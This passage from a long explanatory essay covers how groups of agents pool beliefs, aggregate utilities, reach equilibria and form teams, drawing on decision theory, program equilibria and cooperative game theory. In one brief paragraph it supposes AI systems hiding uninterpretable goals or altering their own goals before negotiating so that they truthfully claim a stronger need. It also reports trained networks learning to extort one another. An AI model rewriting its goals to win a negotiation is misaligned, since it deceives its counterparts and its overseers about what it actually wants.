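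| | Hugo stronger | Felix stronger | Felix better armed | Expected utility of duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: Hugo | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Before: Felix | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Before: linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Before: logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |
| After: Hugo | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.67 |
| After: Felix | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After: linear, members update and then pool | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.19 |
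| After: linear, group updates its old pool | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| After: logarithmic, in either order | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under linear pooling, the group rejects the duel if the men update their beliefs before pooling them, and accepts it if they pool first and the group then updates. Such a group cannot keep to a plan, and someone who knows this can offer it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose.

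Logarithmic pooling avoids the problem because it preserves ratios. Hugo thought he was 17 times as likely as Felix to be the stronger one, and Felix thought the two equally likely. Ruling out the third state changes neither ratio, so the group's ratio stays at √17, or about 4.1.

Linear pooling handles merged states better than logarithmic pooling. If the group asks only who would win, Hugo's probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, and Felix's are the reverse, so both rules give each man exactly 0.5. With three states, the linear pool also gave Hugo 0.5, but the logarithmic pool gave him 0.504. Under logarithmic pooling, describing Felix's victory in less detail therefore changes the group's estimate of its probability.

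The difference is small here but can be as large as one half. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. Alice has secretly looked behind the first and Bob behind the second, and neither found it:

| | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The logarithmic pool assigns probability 1 to the door with the prize, because it assigns zero to any door that either member gives zero. This helps only if the member who gave the zero is right. If the group merges the first two doors into "not door 3", both members give door 3 a probability of 0.5, and its pooled probability falls from 1 to 0.5.

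The doors also illustrate an objection to the restricted unanimity condition. Alice and Bob agree on the probability that the prize is behind door 3, so if they care only about expected money, both are indifferent between $50 and a ticket that pays $100 if the prize is there. The condition then requires the group to be indifferent too, although together they know that the ticket is worth $100. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this objection in general terms, and adds that a planner who knew the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition would also know enough to pool their private information.

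Dietrich weakens unanimity further, requiring the group to respect it only when the members share all their beliefs. He also requires that the group update correctly and that small changes in the members' preferences never change the group's preferences abruptly. With three or more states, the only rules that meet these conditions add up the members' utilities and pool their probabilities logarithmically.

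Dietrich agrees that stability under merging matters in practice but doubts that linear pooling provides it. People often revise their own probabilities when someone gives them a finer list of possibilities. For example, Felix might think his victory more likely once someone mentions weapons, and then even the linear pool would change.

### Shifting the weights

Linear pooling can also be consistent with updating if the weights change. Hugo had given a probability of 0.9 to what the men learned, and Felix had given it 0.3. Multiplying their equal weights by these numbers and rescaling gives Hugo 0.75 and Felix 0.25. The pool of their new beliefs is then 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.83, which matches the result of updating the group's pooled belief. The group needs a record of its members' earlier beliefs, since their present beliefs don't show who predicted better.

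Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that when people with different beliefs jointly design a machine to act for them, such as a couple sharing a domestic robot or two nations sharing a powerful AI system, the same shift should apply to how much the machine serves each of them. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

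In the example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets utility 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects utility 0.9 × 30 = 27.

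A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't offer them this bet. It gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if hers is below one third, and splits it if her share is in between. The colour makes no difference, except perhaps in breaking ties. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that after observing *o*, a Pareto-optimal robot must choose the action that maximises

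*w*ₐ *P*ₐ(*o*) *E*ₐ[*U*ₐ] + *w*ᵦ *P*ᵦ(*o*) *E*ᵦ[*U*ᵦ]

The robot uses each person's own beliefs to estimate what an action is worth to that person. It then multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. Over many observations, the person who predicts better gains influence. If Alice and Bob always make the same predictions, their relative weights don't change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

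This does not contradict the impossibility theorems. The robot behaves like a single agent that is unsure whether Alice is right about the world and deserves to have her wishes met, or Bob is right and deserves to have his met. Its values therefore depend on the facts, a dependence that the standard model of a group agent rules out.

The bet is also a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob expect 54 between them but will receive 30, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) counts a change as an improvement only if some single belief, held by everyone, would make everyone want it. The bet fails this test because both would expect more than 20 from it only if red and green each had a probability above two thirds, which is impossible.

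Whether the bet is a good idea depends on whom the robot serves. If Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract and neither will change their mind about the colour, both will choose the bet over splitting the cake, but a parent who wanted both of them to have a good afternoon would split it.

Critch notes that his result does not determine which weights the parties should start with. Ignoring Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal, although he would never agree to it. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other. If Bob had seen the cake, Alice should change her mind rather than bet against him.

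### Should a group obey the independence axiom?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group, like its members, maximises expected utility. The group's preferences must therefore satisfy the independence axiom: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with the same chance of a third. As a result, the group can never prefer a coin toss between two options to each of those options, since the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs.

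In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that this excludes an ordinary idea of fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Alice and Bob, who need it equally. If the group's utility is the same whoever gets it, a coin toss is no better than giving it to Alice. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance. Amartya Sen developed the objection, and Harsanyi responded in 1975 (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). Harsanyi held that people who choose on behalf of society must meet the same standards of rational choice that apply to individuals.

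Another defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because a doctor picked someone else, and a group can give the two outcomes different utilities. It can then prefer the toss and still obey the axiom. This works in the kidney case, but if every apparent violation justifies a finer description, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

A more recent objection is that a group that maximises a weighted sum of utilities can't value an even split for its own sake. The example again has two agents and a cake, but now each agent's utility is exactly proportional to their share. The group gives the whole cake to whichever of the two, Alice or Bob, has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, every division is as good as any other, and a tiny bribe could decide which one the group chooses.

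Defenders reply that people with such utilities have no reason to want an even split, since they value half a cake for certain the same as a half chance of a whole one. They can even gain from the weighted sum. Suppose a budget can buy two cakes for one person or one for the other, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one whose cakes are cheaper. A group with equal weights spends everything on the cheaper cakes, so each person expects one cake. Dividing the budget equally would give each an expected 0.75. If half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one, as it was to the robot's owners, equal weights produce an even split anyway.

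The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. In his approach, known as geometric rationality, a group maximises the weighted geometric mean of its members' expected utilities:

*E*[*U*ₐ]^*w*ₐ × *E*[*U*ᵦ]^*w*ᵦ

With equal weights and a whole cake worth 1, giving it all to Alice scores √(1 × 0) = 0. Splitting it scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and so does tossing a coin for it. The group therefore strictly prefers the toss to giving the cake to either person, which violates independence. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the rule needs no common unit, though it does need a zero point for each person, such as what they would get without an agreement.

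The group has to take the mean of its members' expected utilities. Dietrich points out that it could instead take the geometric mean of members' utilities for each outcome and still maximise expected utility, but this would violate unanimity badly. For example, one person gets nothing whoever wins the toss, so the toss would score 0. Giving each person a crumb, worth 0.01 to them, would score 0.01. The group would therefore choose the crumbs even though both members prefer the toss.

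The main difficulty for Garrabrant's rule comes after the coin lands. If Alice wins, giving her the cake scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.5, so a group that recalculated after each toss would never stop tossing. Garrabrant answers that rational agents should be able to keep to an earlier agreement, or even one they did not make but would have, so the group honours the first toss. This is reasonable, but it makes the group's choices depend on its past as well as on what can still happen.

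Defenders of weighted sums also point out that if the members can use lotteries and agree on probabilities, every Pareto-optimal agreement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Garrabrant's rule picks one of these agreements, so in any single decision a weighted sum with suitable weights and a suitable tie-break could produce the same result. The disagreement is about whether the weights should stay fixed when the options change. Fixed weights make a group's choices consistent from one decision to the next, but they can leave one member with nothing every time.

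### Reasons to misreport

All of these rules need to know the members' utilities, and usually the only way to find out is to ask. Suppose Alice and Bob choose a restaurant by adding up scores between 0 and 1:

| | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Bob can lower his score for Thai food to 0.2. The totals become 1.2 for Thai and 1.5 for Indian, so the group goes to the Indian restaurant. Limiting the scale to 1 stops him from multiplying all his scores by ten, but not from exaggerating the difference between two restaurants.

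The other rules have similar problems. Bob gains under Garrabrant's rule by claiming that he would do well without an agreement, because this raises his zero point. Critch expects the owners of a shared machine to exaggerate their alternatives in the same way, and perhaps to misstate their beliefs. In the budget example, both would claim that their own cakes were cheap to provide.

Some procedures do not require anyone to report a utility. If Bob cuts the cake and Alice chooses a piece, Bob can guarantee himself what he considers half by cutting evenly, and Alice can get what she considers at least half. Nobody has an equally neat method for most other decisions. This is one reason some theorists want agents to bargain over how they will make decisions, instead of merging their utilities once and for all.

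AI systems might be able to prove what their goals are. For instance, two of them could jointly build a successor, each check that the successor has the agreed utility function, and then give it their resources. But if a system's goals are spread across a neural network that nobody can interpret, there may be no utility function to copy. Even a system with readable goals could change them before negotiating, so that it truthfully reports a stronger need for whatever is being divided.

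## What equilibrium analysis says about a group

Equilibrium analysis treats the members of a group as separate agents, unlike an aggregation rule. It assigns each member a utility function and looks for equilibria, in which no member can gain by changing only their own strategy.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Alice and Bob, strangers who will never deal with each other again, agree to swap cameras by post. Each can send the camera (cooperate) or an empty box (defect), and has to choose before finding out what the other did. In each cell of the table, Alice's utility comes first:

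| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, −5 | 1, 1 |

If Bob sends his camera, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he sends an empty box, she gets 1 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for Bob. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which leaves each with 1 when they could have had 3. Fiona, the farmer, had to know that Alan was rational before she could work out what to do, but Alice doesn't need to know this about Bob, because defecting is better for her whatever he does.

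Neither member of such a pair made a mistake, just as neither farmer did, though people sometimes call the pair irrational. The pair's choices are also coherent, at least in this game. We can see this by treating the pair as a single chooser and restricting its options. If Bob has to cooperate, Alice defects, so the pair "chooses" her lone defection over mutual cooperation. If Bob has to defect, Alice still defects, so the pair chooses mutual defection over her lone cooperation. The same holds with the roles reversed. All these choices fit one ranking, with mutual defection at the top, the two outcomes where only one member defects in the middle, and mutual cooperation at the bottom. But both members prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so this ranking violates the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem.

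In some other games the pair really is incoherent. In matching pennies, suppose Alice wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. If Alice has to show heads, Bob shows tails, so the pair chooses heads–tails over heads–heads. Fixing one player's coin at a time in this way, the pair also chooses tails–tails over heads–tails, tails–heads over tails–tails, and heads–heads over tails–heads. These choices form a cycle, like the one majority voting can produce over three options.

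In the prisoner's dilemma, then, calling the pair "irrational" can only mean that it does badly by its members' own standards. This is a fair criticism of the outcome, but neither Alice nor Bob can act on it alone, because the outcome depends on both their choices. They could change the game by signing a binding agreement, and theories of coalitions start from that possibility.

### A shared signal

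Sometimes members can do better without any agreement, if something outside the game coordinates them. Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards each other on a narrow road, in the game known as chicken:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alice goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in fixed choices, where one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver independently chooses at random and swerves with probability 2/3. Either choice then has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, since going straight gives 2/3 × 7 and swerving gives 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2. In this equilibrium, the drivers crash one time in nine.

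In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a shared device gives each player an instruction, and no player gains by departing from it as long as the others follow theirs. Suppose a device chooses with equal probability whether both drivers swerve, only Alice swerves, or only Bob swerves, then privately tells each driver what to do. If it tells Alice to go straight, she knows that Bob will swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If it tells her to swerve, Bob is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so she expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and 7/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. She obeys in both cases, and so does Bob. Each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never crash.

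The device has to tell each driver only their own instruction. If it announced the whole plan, Alice would go straight whenever it told both of them to swerve. An ordinary traffic light can be public because it always makes exactly one driver give way, but it yields only 4.5 each. A private device can't get both drivers to 6, but it can get them both to 5.25 by telling both to swerve half the time. If it did so more often, the other driver would be so likely to swerve that a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight. In the prisoner's dilemma no signal helps, because defecting is better whatever the message.

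With the signal, the pair can no longer be described as two separate strategies. Each driver still swerves two thirds of the time, and the whole improvement comes from how their choices are coordinated. But the pair is not a single decision-maker. A single decision-maker who cared about both drivers would make both swerve every time, for a total of 12 instead of 10, and would have no reason to keep half of the plan secret from each driver. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that the players' reasoning also remains separate. When Alice considers disobeying, she assumes that Bob will still do what his own message tells him.

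### Programs that read each other

That assumption fails if Bob can find out how Alice makes her decisions. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Researchers described it in the 1980s. If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's CliqueBot defects and he gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game between programs, although it isn't one in the original game. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux,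 Formenti and colleagues (2026) also count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, provided that the other side can inspect them.

Program equilibria can be unfair. Suppose Alice's program defects one time in five and Bob's always cooperates, and each defects for good if the other's text is not the expected one. Alice's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4, and Bob's is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. Bob has no reason to switch, because any other program would get him at most 1. Much the same argument works for any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone, so reading each other's code makes many outcomes possible besides mutual cooperation.

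CliqueBot is also fragile, because two copies that differ by a single comment in the code will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

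Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which looks circular. The argument uses Löb's theorem: if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both cooperate. The argument still works if the two programs are in different programming languages.

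FairBot has one expensive habit, which is that it cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. With Alice and Bob's utilities, the program in each row gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
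| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five, but it isn't necessarily the best program overall, because someone could write a program that rewards cooperation with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to any useful definition of "best".

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux and colleagues use a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a set length, and it still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. They checked their results in the proof language Lean, although some depend on an assumption about the length of certain proofs. They also consider programs with only partial information about each other, such as which family of AI models an opponent belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information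 increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain. It also increased cooperation in a simulated population where more successful programs became more common.

Instead of proving things about the other program, a program can simulate it. But if each program starts by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies a remedy in which a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. With ε at 0.1, a chain of simulations between two such programs averages ten steps. A program that always defected against one of them would expect 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. This method also works on programs that nobody can interpret. But it doesn't extend easily to larger groups, because with three players each simulation starts almost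 two more on average, and the number can grow without end.

### Reasoning between copies

Some people think that Alice and Bob can cooperate without reading anything, if they know that they think alike. If both are perfectly rational and in the same position, the same reasoning will lead them to the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so each should cooperate. Versions of this argument go back to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality, and thought it should apply to anyone who knows that the others reason about as well as they do.

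People who think alike don't always act alike. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1985), Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a fortune to anyone who replies, provided nobody else does. Nobody wins if all twenty reply or if none does. The best common policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it lands on one particular number, which gives a 38 per cent chance that exactly one will reply.

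Critics answer that Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's. She does better by defecting whatever he has decided, gaining 2 if he cooperates and 6 if he defects. Even if both will choose alike, it doesn't follow that he would have chosen differently if she had. The two sides rely on different theories of decision. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, and Alice's cooperation is good news about Bob if he thinks as she does. If she believes that his choice will match hers with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if *p* is above 5/6.

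Two copies of one computer program, given the same input, could easily pass that threshold, but two people who merely regard each other as sensible probably couldn't. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, objected that a rational player has to be ready for opponents who reason differently. Otherwise he is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and says his play would have won if only the others had played correctly.

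CliqueBot doesn't settle this dispute, because it checks whether the other program is the same instead of assuming it, and defects if the two differ. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which extends superrational thinking to games where the players' positions differ, notes that a program equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the programs would still have matched if one player had chosen differently. Superrationality needs that guarantee. Cases where the players are similar but not identical are harder still, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds that writers on superrationality had discussed only informally whether to cooperate with anyone other than an exact copy.

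### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues turn evidential reasoning into an equilibrium concept. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting, so each uses a single model to predict its own actions and everyone else's. When an agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it would take it. If it thinks another agent may be a copy of itself, its own action is evidence about what the other will do.

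A set of strategies and models is a subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own model, with its own action counted as evidence about the others.
- Each agent's model correctly predicts the course of play, so nothing that happens ever contradicts it.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can meet both. However, if Alice is certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob defects given that Alice defects is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. The solution is to start with a model in which they defect together with a tiny probability ε and cooperate together with probability 1 − ε. If Alice defects in this model, Bob certainly defects too (ε/ε = 1), and this remains true as ε shrinks to zero. Alice therefore expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bob reasons in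 the same way, and both see what they predicted.

If Alice's beliefs about Bob do not depend on her own action, she defects because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever Bob does. Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this for repeated games in which players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. When players don't treat their own actions as evidence, any subjective embedded equilibrium leads to the same course of play as some ordinary (Nash) equilibrium.

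The concept is weak because it hardly constrains beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Alice will keep cooperating as long as she believes that, if she defected, Bob would defect with a probability of at least one half. She never defects, so she never finds out whether this is true. Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but an outcome where only one agent cooperates is not, because the cooperator gets −5 and knows that defecting never gives less than 1. If the agents also have to learn what their payoffs are, even this restriction disappears. Alice might keep sending cameras to a cheat because she believes that posting an empty box would lead to a ruinous lawsuit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this more general setting, *any* combination of deterministic strategies belongs to some subjective embedded equilibrium.

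They also define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all the agents share one rule for predicting what would happen if an agent acted differently. This requirement excludes some of the stranger cases, but the rule has to come from outside the theory, for example from a designer who knows that the agents are copies.

The equilibrium the agents reach therefore depends on their initial beliefs. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so threats and promises don't affect their choices. Each starts with some belief that the other is a copy. If that belief is strong enough, they defect for a while, take the growing record of matching moves as evidence that they are copies, and then cooperate for ever. If it is too weak, they defect for ever, because two unrelated agents who always defect would produce the same record.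 Meulemans and colleagues favour a strong initial belief on grounds of simplicity, because a world with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. This is reasonable for copies of one AI model, but an agent that applied it to strangers would lose 5 each time it mistook a defector for a copy and cooperated.

### Training agents to cooperate

Agents who care about the future have a more familiar reason to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob trade repeatedly, and after each trade there is a probability *d* of another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and defecting now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperation is an equilibrium if *d* is at least one half. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and AI systems that learn by trial and error often end up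 in that equilibrium.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) describes a way of training small neural networks that avoids this. The networks played games of 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators scored 1 each and two defectors scored 0, while a lone defector scored 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against fixed strategies, each with a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The network had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced.

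The researchers tried two learning methods, ten times each. One was a standard method that adjusts a network's behaviour according to its rewards. The other, inspired by the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, trains a network to predict its own actions and its opponent's, and to use those predictions to choose better moves. With both methods, the networks learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect instead if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each network at the start what kind of opponent it faced.

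To find out why, the researchers used the prediction method to study the process in stages. A network trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and adapt to it within a single game. The researchers then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating while often defecting itself, and took the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and each pushed the other into cooperating. This last step was less reliable with the standard method, and in some runs the networks began to cooperate but later went back to defecting.

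These results are good evidence that a varied set of opponents can lead selfish learners to cooperate, but only weak evidence for evidential reasoning. Weis and colleagues prove that if networks using the prediction method converge with perfect models, their behaviour is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. However, the standard method, in which networks don't predict their own actions, also produced cooperation in the mixed training. Players can also reward and punish each other over 100 rounds, so they can cooperate without treating their own choices as evidence. A single round between copies would be a better test of evidential reasoning.

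### No belief or goal for the group

Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one a group will reach. Even when one is better for everybody, as conditional cooperation is in the repeated game, a player who expects the others to defect has no reason to cooperate first. Team reasoning, in which each member asks what "we" should do, is a proposed solution to this problem.

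Equilibrium analysis also attributes every belief and goal to a particular member. If Alice and Bob exchange cameras every month, they may do so because they are copies, have read each other's programs or want to keep trading. None of these explanations requires a goal that belongs to the pair. An observer could add one, such as the ranking with mutual defection at the top that fitted the one-off game, but that ranking was worked out from Alice's and Bob's separate choices and predicts nothing that their own utilities don't already predict. By Dennett's test, it gives no more reason to call the pair an agent than the lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is gives to call the lectern one.

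## Coalitions, and teams that share a goal but not their information

Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, and team theory assumes that they all want the same thing. Either assumption removes the problem that Alice and Bob faced in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Dividing what a coalition earns

Cooperative game theory describes a group by its characteristic function *v*, which gives the amount that the members of each possible coalition can earn together. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo decide by majority vote who gets a prize worth 1. Any two of them, or all three, can take the prize, so *v* is 1 for those coalitions and 0 for one person alone.

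The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. The shares must add up to what the whole group earns, and the members of each coalition *S* must together get at least *v*(*S*). In the majority game, each pair must therefore get at least 1:

*a* + *b* ≥ 1, *a* + *c* ≥ 1, *b* + *c* ≥ 1

Adding these up gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so the three would need 1.5 between them. They have only 1, so the core is empty. If they start with a third each, Ada and Ben can exclude Cleo and take a half each. Cleo can then offer Ben 0.6 and keep 0.4, and Ada can outbid her.

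Lloyd Shapley proposed a different solution in 1951, based on what each player contributes. The players join one at a time, and a player's Shapley value is the average amount their arrival adds, taken over all possible orders. In the majority game, the second player to arrive adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and each player's share from two games played together is the sum of their shares from each game. None of these conditions requires the division to be stable. If Ada had a veto, so that a winning coalition needed her and at least one other person, her Shapley value would be 2/3 and the others' 1/6 each. The core would give her everything,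 because Ben and Cleo could each undercut the other.

Bullard's *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* suggests using a coalitional skill game to sort AI agents into teams. Each agent has certain skills, each task requires certain skills, and a coalition's value is the total reward for the tasks its members can perform. The designer looks for the best way to split the agents into teams, and can subtract a safety penalty from the value.

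This theory concerns what coalitions earn and who gets it. The characteristic function gives the amount each coalition can earn. This assumes that the coalition already knows how to earn it, and something outside the model, such as contract law, holds the members to their agreement. The theory assigns no beliefs to a coalition, and in the majority game it doesn't predict which pair will form.

### A team with one goal

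The economist Jacob Marschak described a simpler kind of organisation, which he called a team, in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). He and Roy Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book. The members of a team share one payoff, so nobody has a reason to lie. They also start with the same beliefs, but they see different things and control different decisions. The theory takes the shared goal as given and leaves theories of team reasoning to explain why members would adopt it.

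The problem is to choose a rule for each member in advance. If member *i* observes *y*ᵢ and follows the rule γᵢ, the team wants the rules that maximise

*E*[*u*(γ₁(*y*₁), …, γₙ(*y*ₙ), *s*)]

where *s* is the true state of the world and *u* is the shared payoff. Each rule can use only what that member knows. The team can also choose who observes what and who reports to whom, if it counts the costs.

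*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) studies managers who each control one ingredient of a joint product. Suppose Alice makes bicycle frames and Bob makes wheels. A bicycle sells for $100, and a frame or a pair of wheels sells for $30 on its own. Each morning, Alice has either 4 or 10 frames and Bob has either 4 or 10 pairs of wheels, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each sees only their own stock and decides how much of it to send to the assembly shop, where unmatched parts are wasted.

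If they both knew both stocks, each would send the smaller of the two numbers. Without messages, Arrow proved, the best rule is for each manager to send everything up to a fixed ceiling, which is the same for all of them. Here the ceiling is 4, because a fifth frame is useful only if Bob also has 10 pairs of wheels and sends more than 4. Alice and Bob could also talk:

| Rule | Expected income | Expected messages |
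|---|---|---|
| No messages; each sends 4 | $580 | 0 |
| Alice reports when she has 10 and sends them all; Bob matches her if he can | $595 | 0.5 |
| Alice reports when she has 10; Bob replies if he has 10 too; both then send 10 | $640 | 0.75 |

The conversation is the best of these rules if a message costs less than $80, and silence is best if it costs more. The report without a reply is never best, because it beats silence only when a message costs less than $30, and at that price the reply is worth paying for too.

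A team can also settle on rules that are worse than the best available. If Bob sends no wheels, Alice should send no frames, and vice versa. They then sell everything separately and expect $420. Control theorists call such rules person-by-person optimal because no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) describes this as the analogue of a Nash equilibrium. The problem of several equilibria therefore remains even when a shared goal removes the conflict of interest.

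It is also unclear what the pair believes. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know it. On a morning when both have 10, Alice and Bob have distributed knowledge that they could build ten bicycles. Under the silent rule they build four and earn $240 less than they could. An observer who treated the pair as a single agent with all its members' knowledge would predict the wrong number of bicycles, even though the pair is following its best silent rule.

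### Who should observe what

Information also takes time to collect. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, consider two sensors that measure independent, changing quantities, each with variance σ². Someone estimating the current average of the two can use either one sensor's current reading or both readings from τ seconds ago. Using the current reading gives a mean squared error of σ²/4, because the other quantity is unknown. Using the older pair gives an error of (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/*T*)), where *T* measures how slowly the quantities change. The single current reading is therefore better once the pair is older than about 0.35*T*, or about 21 minutes if *T* is an hour.

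The best distance to look also depends on the decision. In a simulated ring of 64 nodes, Moeller and Krishnamachari varied only how far away conditions mattered to each node's choice. When they increased that reach from 0.7 steps to 6, the best distance to look rose from one step to five. Their comparison requires all of an agent's readings to be the same age. An agent that can keep its fresh local reading never does worse by adding old distant ones, because it can ignore them.

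Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compared two arrangements for a firm with many processes. In one, the resource manager knows everything but each process manager knows only local conditions. In the other, everyone knows everything. In large teams, the extra communication has approximately no value, because good and bad luck average out across the processes. Each process manager can therefore predict fairly well how scarce the resource will be.

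People don't find these solutions easily. In a 1974 experiment reported in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few did any calculations, and only 10 per cent chose the best system.

### Messages that may not arrive

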